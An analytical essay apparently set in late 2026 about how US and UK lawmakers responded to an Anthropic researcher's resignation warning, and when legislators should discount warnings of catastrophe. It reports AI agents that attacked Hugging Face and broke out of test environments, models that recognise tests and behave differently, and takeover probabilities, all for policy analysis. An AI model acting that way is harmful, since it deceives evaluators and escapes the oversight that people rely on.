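Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon, and Benton called his account "broadly accurate".

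This is good evidence for Coxon's claim that people who build AI hold this belief. It is weaker evidence of how many of them hold it, because all three work on safety and colleagues who disagreed may have stayed silent. It doesn't show that the belief is correct. Hubinger's admission about the missing plan may be more useful to a legislator than his 10%, because a committee can ask Anthropic for a plan and have outside experts read it.

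### Three days in Congress

On 9 September, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wanted a new federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked for urgent talks with China, and Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman about the Hugging Face attack. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said on the talk show *The View*, "This is scary stuff." He and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar hoped to advance a bill she was writing that would require developers to work with government experts to test models for nuclear and biological threats.

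Few of these ideas were new. Lieu promoted the bill he had introduced in July, and Bernie Sanders, who already wanted to ban superintelligence, promised a bill to do so. Josh Hawley announced a Senate investigation, but it was about the Hugging Face attack. It seems Coxon more often gave members a reason to talk about proposals they already favoured than changed their minds.

Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times, said this was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". That can't be true of the Senate, where researchers had testified about AI since 2023, sometimes with more evidence than Coxon offered. It may be truer of the House, although members there could have heard such warnings earlier if they had looked for them.

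Senator Adam Schiff of California came close to admitting that he had underestimated AI. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he wrote on 13 September that AI was advancing "far more rapidly than we originally assumed it would". He doesn't say what he had originally assumed, so nobody can measure the error. He also wrote that he had heard about the threat to humanity for years, which suggests that the warnings had reached him long before he treated them as urgent. He liked the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies, and three months later he introduced a bill that relied on independent organisations to check models.

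The response in the UK was smaller. A former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models, according to Lichtenberg.

### Members who disagreed

Dozens of members is still a small share of the 535 in Congress, and the leaders who set its schedule did little. House Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote the following week on a bill about data centres, but gave no sign of wanting broader AI rules, according to Solender. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the kill switch bill, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for careful policymaking. The senior House Democrat who told Axios that Coxon was wrong also conceded that Congress needed "a better handle" on AI.

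President Trump opposed binding rules because he expected a great deal from AI. At the United Nations on 22 September, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" it. He said he would call the technology "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake, and that whoever won superintelligence would win overall. A researcher who convinced him that AI was improving even faster might only have made him keener to race.

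Trump supported some safeguards. He had earlier said he favoured kill switches, and in September he and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord, which AP describes as largely voluntary, to have auditors assess safety. In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

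Some Republicans questioned Coxon's motives, including Cruz, who also found his warning scary. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts about whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that give to liberal causes and warn that AI could destroy civilization. Some of these groups have ties to people at Anthropic. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own, and Hindustan Times reports no evidence that he had coordinated with anyone. Coordination might help explain how his post spread, but it would not show that the three colleagues who agreed with him were wrong or lying about their beliefs.

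### Briefings and hearings

Sanders invited senators from both parties to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. The Senate's forums in 2023 had featured several chief executives, but this briefing had no speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, so senators could ask questions without the companies in the room. It had no prominent sceptic either. Cotra was probably the most useful speaker for senators who distrusted forecasts, because she could describe an attack that had already happened.

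The next day, Representative Jay Obernolte complained at an industry conference that passing his own AI legislation was "a frustratingly slow process." He and Lori Trahan had split their long June draft into 11 bills so that eight committees wouldn't all have to review the same bill. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the House Science Committee had approved its share in July but that none had reached the floor.

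On 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, which Hawley chaired. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he estimates about a 50% chance that AI companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028. Humans now supervise AI systems much as managers supervise employees. If research were automated, he argued, humans would be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, and would depend on the AI's explanations to know what was going on.

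He also challenged the assumption behind most proposals for regulation that tests can show whether a model is safe. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so he expects their behaviour in tests to soon provide "almost no evidence" of how they will behave in new situations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had reasonable-looking scores on tests of their alignment, meaning how reliably they pursue the goals their developers intend. If he is right, Congress could require more tests by law and learn little from the results.

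Kokotajlo asked the senators for much more transparency, because there had been several such incidents and OpenAI had let METR investigate only one, with six days on its premises. He also wanted companies to use less of their computing power to automate AI research. By his account, OpenAI and Anthropic use about half of theirs for AI research and development, and he suggested 10% as an example of a lower share. He said senators could tell whether companies were really slowing down by checking whether progress towards automated research had visibly slowed. His forecast deserves more caution, because in his *AI 2027* scenario, AI could by now handle much longer tasks than it actually can.

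The New York City Council held its own hearing on 5 October, the first for all 51 members since 2022. Coxon volunteered to testify. The council subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a step it rarely takes. Turner had left Google DeepMind in June over Google's deal with the Pentagon. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he had sent DeepMind's chief executive 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures, which two policy executives were still evaluating when Google signed the deal.

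Coxon told the council he had spent his last weeks at Anthropic trying to automate his own job. He said AI now wrote most of the code at such companies and "people do not check it that carefully anymore." This may have been his most useful public statement, because an auditor could look at how a company reviews its code.

The witnesses' probabilities were harder to use because they were for three different outcomes, and only Hubinger's had a date. Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path, Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three, and Hubinger put the chance of extinction at more than 10%. A council member therefore couldn't average them or tell who was the most worried. Representatives of the AI companies couldn't say how large the risk was.

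### From a ban to detailed bills

On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants Congress to act, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach".

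The bill's definitions may explain some of this caution. They include the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). METR found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, and the agents in July had entered a secured system. If a model had to meet only one of these criteria, the bill could ban AI that already exists.

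In the election on 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result doesn't separate voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about extinction. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. *The Congress that could decide AI*, the text of a podcast by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing to the Democrats.

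Members then published more detailed proposals:

| Bill | Main sponsors | Main rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Largest developers must be able to shut down their systems, and the government can order them to | Introduced on 23 July; in committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Independent organisations check frontier models | First version, with Obernolte, introduced on 23 July; Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November |
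| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI | Introduced in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Government evaluators test models inside companies | Discussion draft, published on 2 December |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Developers need approval to release an advanced model | Introduced on 3 December |

Some of the other ideas weren't yet bills. The National AI Charter Act, which would require the largest AI companies to get Congress's approval to operate, was only a framework, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

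Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act stronger than MONITOR and FRONTIER, the other two bills that would set up a new federal regulator. Under SAFE, the government could block an unsafe model, and developers would be liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to oversee the work, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. SAFE was the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

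Most of SAFE's rules would take effect only after 18 months, although the government could order emergency halts almost at once. Even if Congress passed the bill early in 2027, most would start in the second half of 2028, close to the date by which Kokotajlo sees a 50% chance that AI research will be automated.

Trahan's bill shows most clearly what changed in the autumn, because it has versions from before and after. The July version would have blocked some state rules, but the November outline would let states keep stronger protections, according to Broadband Breakfast. The outline also added a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Trahan may have become more worried. But Obernolte, who wanted to limit state rules, hadn't joined her on the new version, and she had less need to compromise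 with him because her party had just won a majority.

A bill would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which a minority can use to block a vote. If every Democrat supported the bill, it would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican House members. 80,000 Hours thinks that getting 60 votes is probably achievable, but that overriding a veto would take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation.

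### Why did this warning travel?

Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with those of two researchers who had resigned earlier, Jan Leike from OpenAI and Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic. Their circumstances differed in several ways:

| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | Over 100 million within days |
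| Recent attack by a company's own agents | No | No | Yes |
| Public opinion on data centres | Hardly an issue yet | Turning against them | At least 71% opposed one nearby |
| Time until the next national election | Six months | Nine months | Two months |

One person can view a post many times, so the view counts don't show how many people saw it, although Lichtenberg at one point refers to 100 million accounts. A view also doesn't mean that anyone read to the end or believed the post. Even so, a gap this large is unlikely to come only from how X counts views.

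Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the difference in wording may have mattered a lot. Leike complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", which sounds like a dispute inside a company. Sharma said the world was in peril. Coxon said that AI could kill everyone within about four years and that the people building it knew this. Readers need no background to understand that claim, and it's easy to repeat.

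Support from Coxon's colleagues probably helped more with journalists than with the public. A reporter could now quote the head of Anthropic's alignment science team as well as a 27-year-old who had just left, and the company couldn't easily dismiss Coxon as misinformed. But his colleagues' replies drew on an audience his post already had, so they can't explain why it started to spread.

The Hugging Face attack gave people a reason to believe Coxon. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also rely on it more than on any forecast. In her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs complains that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Don Beyer cites recent incidents and experts' warnings. Neither mentions Coxon. The attack can't be the whole explanation, though, because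 Congress reacted much less to "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure.

The same comparison limits how much the data-centre backlash can explain, because polls had turned against data centres by March, before the July letter. By September, 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates. People already angry with AI companies may have been quicker to share a post accusing them of recklessness. That would help explain the post's reach, but it wouldn't mean those people thought AI was powerful.

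The election explains Congress's response better than it explains the post's reach. Few of the people who shared the post were running for office, while members of Congress with two months left to campaign needed an answer for voters who had seen it. British politicians also responded, even though they had no general election that autumn. This is weak evidence that politicians would have responded without an election, because Lichtenberg's account includes only two British politicians, and ControlAI had spent two years briefing their colleagues.

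The post may also have spread because people were already sharing it. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep repeating it. A cascade can start with something trivial, such as which accounts happened to share the post in the first hour. It can spread a correct warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's 100 million views don't make him more credible than Sharma.

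Congressional offices could also have relied on each other's judgement. Suppose a staffer doubts Coxon's claim but sees that two other offices have called for action. She assumes that they looked into it, trusts their judgement over her own and advises her boss to call for action too. The next office sees three statements, although the third adds no information. After fifty statements, it may still be the case that only two offices have examined the evidence. The members' varied responses count somewhat against this explanation, because members who were copying each other would probably have backed the same few proposals.

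These explanations are hard to separate because most of the conditions were present together in September. Coxon resigned soon after an attack, with an election approaching and the industry unpopular. Coxon also had supportive colleagues and posted a frightening sentence. Few or none of these conditions applied to Leike and Sharma. Some applied to the July letter, but it was a cautious group statement rather than one person's resignation. The next prominent resignation may partly test the election's effect if it comes in early 2027, when the election is over. But Congress has now heard the warning once, and members may react differently the second time for that reason alone.

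## When is a legislator right to discount a warning?

The senior House Democrat who told Solender that extreme predictions usually undermine a person's credibility was using a rule of thumb that saves time but would also dismiss a true warning of something extreme. A better reason to discount a warning is that the legislator would probably have heard it even if there were no danger. She can also believe the warning but reject the proposed remedy because its drawbacks outweigh its likely benefits.

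### The sceptic's case

A sceptic can first point to disagreement among experts. Gary Marcus and Andrew Ng have read the same published research as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and they don't think a catastrophe is close. A legislator can't settle that argument herself. She probably also hears more from the worried side, because a researcher who thinks AI is an ordinary technology has little reason to go to Washington to say so.

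Disagreement about a warning doesn't justify treating the danger as zero. If a legislator trusts two groups equally, and one puts the chance of a disaster at 10% and the other puts it near zero, her own estimate should be about 5%.

Insiders may also gain from making their product seem powerful, or from rules that only large companies can afford to follow. That's a good reason to give a chief executive's warning little weight, but self-interest can motivate reassurances too. Hansen and Tickner's 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, cites leaked documents about companies that recruited reputable scientists to dispute hazards, whether or not the hazards were real.

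A legislator is right to give agreement among colleagues less weight than agreement among people who reached the same view independently. When several Anthropic researchers agree that AI could kill everyone, they may have learned it from the same papers or from each other, and the company may attract people who already believed it. They could still be right, since people who share good evidence will also agree.

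Extreme claims are hard to check in time. Nobody can test in 2026 whether AI will kill everyone by 2030, and if 2030 passes without disaster, the forecaster can choose a later date. But an extreme claim usually depends on smaller ones that someone can check sooner, such as how much of a company's research AI already does. If a researcher can't name any of these smaller claims, the legislator has good reason to doubt him.

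Acting on a false warning can do harm. Rules on AI could delay a useful medicine or protect big companies from small competitors. False alarms may also make people less willing to listen next time. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* suggests that the public reacted less to health scares after 1989 partly because it had heard too many.

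These costs depend on what the government does, and it often has options besides a ban or doing nothing. In the late 1970s, US officials considered banning nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, because they can form carcinogens in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. Hansen and Tickner describe how the Department of Agriculture instead ordered producers to use less nitrite and add a compound, such as vitamin C, that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no detectable levels of the carcinogens.

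### Warnings and promises that failed

On 22 March 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", its word for combining computers with automatic machines. The committee expected almost unlimited production with ever fewer workers, and therefore rising unemployment. It wanted large public works and an income for everyone, whether or not they had a job. It also sent copies to the leaders of both parties in Congress. The White House replied promptly.

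The predicted mass unemployment didn't happen. The US unemployment rate fell from about 5% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, helped by a tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War. The committee was right that machines were replacing workers, but it underestimated how many other jobs a growing economy would create. Thirteen days before the memorandum, Johnson (1964) had already proposed a national commission on automation in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*. That was a sensible response to an uncertain forecast, because a commission is much easier to undo than a new system of incomes.

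AI's founders made promises that failed in a similar way. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He argued that methods that worked on small puzzles failed on realistic problems because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. British funding for AI then shrank.

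Lighthill was right to doubt Simon's timetable, but he was criticising the methods of his day, which relied mainly on search. Today's language models learn from enormous numbers of examples, so a sceptic who quotes Lighthill against them needs a new argument that they will fail. The episode is better evidence that people who build a technology can sincerely misjudge its pace by decades.

The US government's response to swine flu in 1976 did more direct harm. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918–1919 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. As far as experts knew, every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford wanted to "gamble on the side of caution" and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

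About 40 million of some 200 million Americans got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people than unvaccinated people, so the government suspended the programme. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. According to *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with the physician Harvey Fineberg, the credibility of public health also suffered.

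Neustadt and Fineberg wrote *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), an investigation of the swine flu vaccination programme, for the next health secretary. Their chapter *Reflections* criticises officials for combining two decisions with different deadlines, not for taking the warning seriously. The government had to order vaccine quickly, but it could have waited for a second outbreak before injecting anyone. Almost every expert had told the head of the Center for Disease Control that a pandemic was less likely than not.

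Health officials were also proud of refusing to put a number on the chance of a pandemic. They told Ford only that it was possible, with unknown probability, which remained true no matter how many months passed without a new outbreak. Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials should have stated in advance what evidence would make them change course, and what they would do instead.

It is harder to say whether the year-2000 computer problem was a false alarm. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. *Book review* (2018), by Bayesian Investor, a blogger who invests for a living, lists the problem among the failed warnings. Critics point out that Italy and Russia had prepared much less than the US but also had few serious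 failures.

Defenders of the repairs reply that engineers found real faults when they set clocks forward in tests, and that countries which started late could use software others had already fixed. Some faults also escaped the repairs. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome in the pregnancies of more than 150 women. Some harm would have come if nobody had acted, so the warning was not strictly a false alarm, but the experience of Italy and Russia suggests that other countries could have spent less.

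If a government acts and no disaster follows, that alone doesn't show whether the action was necessary. The best evidence comes from places that did little. Such places may be hard to find for AI, because companies sell the same few frontier models in most of the world.

### Why remembered warnings tend to be true

The warnings people remember are a poor guide to how often warnings are right. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, and R.P. Eddy began their book *Warnings* (2017) by looking at disasters. Clarke told Big Think that the inquiry after a disaster almost always found an expert who had predicted it. But no one holds an inquiry into a disaster that never happened, so this method misses the experts whose warnings were wrong.

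An analyst foresaw that Citigroup would nearly collapse in 2008. Bayesian Investor points out that thousands of similarly competent people warn that something is wrong with some company. He ignores most of them because he sees too little difference between the warnings that come true and those that don't. Einstein's letter and the warning about the ozone layer are also famous because they came true.

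The bias can also work the other way. If people act on a warning and prevent the harm, the warning may later look foolish, as did warnings about some of the computer faults that engineers repaired before 2000.

Allan Mazur, of Syracuse University, avoided much of this problem by starting with the warnings. He took 31 public controversies about technology between 1948 and 1971 from a list another researcher had compiled in the 1970s, then used later science to judge each warning. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that 18 were valid and 13 were not. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more often true than those from a government official or a campaign group. How much effort journalists or sources put into publicity made no difference.

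Mazur's 58% is too high to use as the general chance that a warning is true. His cases had already become national controversies, so his list leaves out warnings that everyone ignored. Most of his cases concerned products already in use, whose effects scientists could eventually measure. His pattern also has exceptions, such as Rachel Carson, who made the pesticide DDT notorious but wrote as a journalist and citizen, not as a researcher at an institution.

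Hansen and Tickner examined the opposite accusation, that governments overreact. (This is Steffen Foss Hansen, not the climate scientist.) They searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. They then compared each case with the conclusions of international scientific bodies, or with national reviews and journal articles if there were none. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce the risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more on their scale) that the risk wasn't real.

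| What Hansen and Tickner concluded | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No government had acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm that led to regulation | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

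The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, the irradiation of food and a disease of corn. The table doesn't show that only 4 warnings in 88 are false. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism led some parents to refuse the vaccine, but it isn't among the four because no government restricted the vaccine. Some of the unsettled cases may also have been false alarms. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization, for example, found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

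Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments ignored. Their count can't support that comparison, because they didn't collect ignored dangers in the same way. They also acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. The count does show that critics often dismiss warnings as false alarms too soon, since nearly a third of the examples those critics cited were real risks.

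### How much one more warning adds

A legislator can use arithmetic to decide how far a warning should change her mind. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI. Suppose she thinks, before she hears from anyone, that a danger has a 2% chance of being real, and that experts give a warning like this one in 80% of cases where the danger is real and in 10% of cases where it isn't.

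Out of 1,000 such dangers, 20 are real and 980 are not. She would hear a warning about 16 of the real ones and 98 of the others, so the chance that the danger is real after one warning is

16 / (16 + 98) ≈ 14%.

The warning has made the danger seven times as likely, yet it is still probably false. Now suppose a second expert, who has looked at separate evidence and hasn't spoken to the first, gives the same warning. He would do so in 80% of the 16 real cases and 10% of the 98 others, which leaves 12.8 and 9.8. The chance rises to

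12.8 / (12.8 + 9.8) ≈ 57%.

If the second expert only repeats the first, he would have warned in all 114 cases, and the chance stays at 14%. Most colleagues fall between these extremes. If the second expert copies the first in half of cases and judges independently in the rest, his warning raises the chance only to about 21%, so even partial copying removes much of the value of a second opinion.

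She doesn't have to believe that a danger is probable before she acts. A measure is worth taking if

p × H > C,

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *H* is the harm the measure would avert if it is, and *C* is the cost of the measure. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and avert $10 billion of damage. She should support it only if the danger is more than 10% likely, so one warning is enough here. If a cheaper measure would cost $50 million and avert $5 billion, it was already worth taking at 2%, before anyone had warned her.

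The same rule makes Ford's decision look better than its outcome. The flu pandemic of 1968 cost the US economy $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have averted half of another such loss, the $135 million programme was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above 7%. Including the states' spending and the lawsuits raises that threshold to about 11%. This estimate ignores inflation and the people the vaccine harmed, but it shows that a government can reasonably act on a warning that is probably false. Neustadt and Fineberg's objection still holds, because a stockpile could have kept much of the benefit for less money and at less risk.

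The rule is easy to abuse when the harm is human extinction, because with *H* that large, even a tiny probability seems to justify any measure. But *H* includes only the harm that the measure would avert. If a national ban on advanced AI merely moved the work to less careful companies abroad, it would avert little harm and might increase the danger. A legislator who thinks extinction is possible can therefore still ask for good evidence that a particular bill would make it less likely.

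### Tests of the person who warns

A forecaster's track record is useful if his forecasts were dated, public and about similar questions, but less so when he changes subject. Before September 2001, Clarke was one of the US officials most concerned about al-Qaeda. According to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, he later said that seas could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment put the likely rise by 2100 at about a metre or less. A legislator should also ask for the forecasts that failed, because one success is weak evidence if thousands of people made predictions.

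People often trust a researcher more if he gave up money to speak. The sacrifice makes a lie less likely, but not an honest mistake. In the example, if having to make a sacrifice deterred half of the people who would give false warnings and nobody else, one warning would raise the chance of real danger from 2% to 25% instead of 14%. But a sacrifice also deters people with true warnings. If it deterred half of them too, the chance would still be 14%. A legislator who listens only to people who have resigned will miss what current employees know.

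Checkable predictions are a better test, because the legislator doesn't have to judge the researcher's character. She can ask him to name something that should happen within a year if he is right but not if he is wrong. "AI will keep improving" is no use, since most sceptics expect that too. A forecast that METR's revised tests will show a certain time horizon by a certain month would test his view of how fast AI is improving, though it would provide little evidence about whether AI will escape human control.

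Independent confirmation can test whether the danger is real, if the second person has different evidence and no stake in the first person's conclusion. METR's examination of Anthropic's internal data is stronger confirmation than agreement from another Anthropic employee. Neustadt and Fineberg found that expert panels tend towards "group think", and similarly recommended that competent scientists from outside the influenza field check the reasoning.

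Clarke and Eddy offer a longer checklist, the "Cassandra coefficient". Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, counts 24 factors, which the book groups under the warning, the decision-makers, the person giving the warning and the critics. The factors include whether the event would be unprecedented, whether responsibility is spread among many officials, and whether the person giving the warning has an off-putting personality. Clarke also looks for recognised experts who rely on data and invite others to prove them wrong.

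That invitation is a useful sign because other experts can accept it and report what they find. Many of the other factors explain why people ignore a warning but don't indicate whether it is true, since a crank can also be irritating and predict something unprecedented. The book's seven past cases were all true warnings, so they can't show which features would have distinguished them from false ones.

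Bayesian Investor tried the checklist on the warnings about Bernard Madoff's enormous investment fraud. The man who gave the warnings scored high, but the warning and its critics scored low, and Bayesian Investor concluded that he would have given the warning fairly low priority, even though it was correct. When he began to apply the checklist to other subjects, he kept arriving at "a firm 'maybe'". Clarke and Eddy might not object, since Garber notes that they meant it to guide an analyst's judgement, not replace it.

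They also propose a National Warning Office in the White House to look for coming disasters. Bayesian Investor thinks it would be cheap enough to try but doubts it would make much difference. The office might be most useful if it recorded every serious warning the government receives, with a date and a probability, and checked years later what happened. Legislators lack the figure they most need, which is how often experts give such warnings when there is no danger, and these records would help them estimate it.
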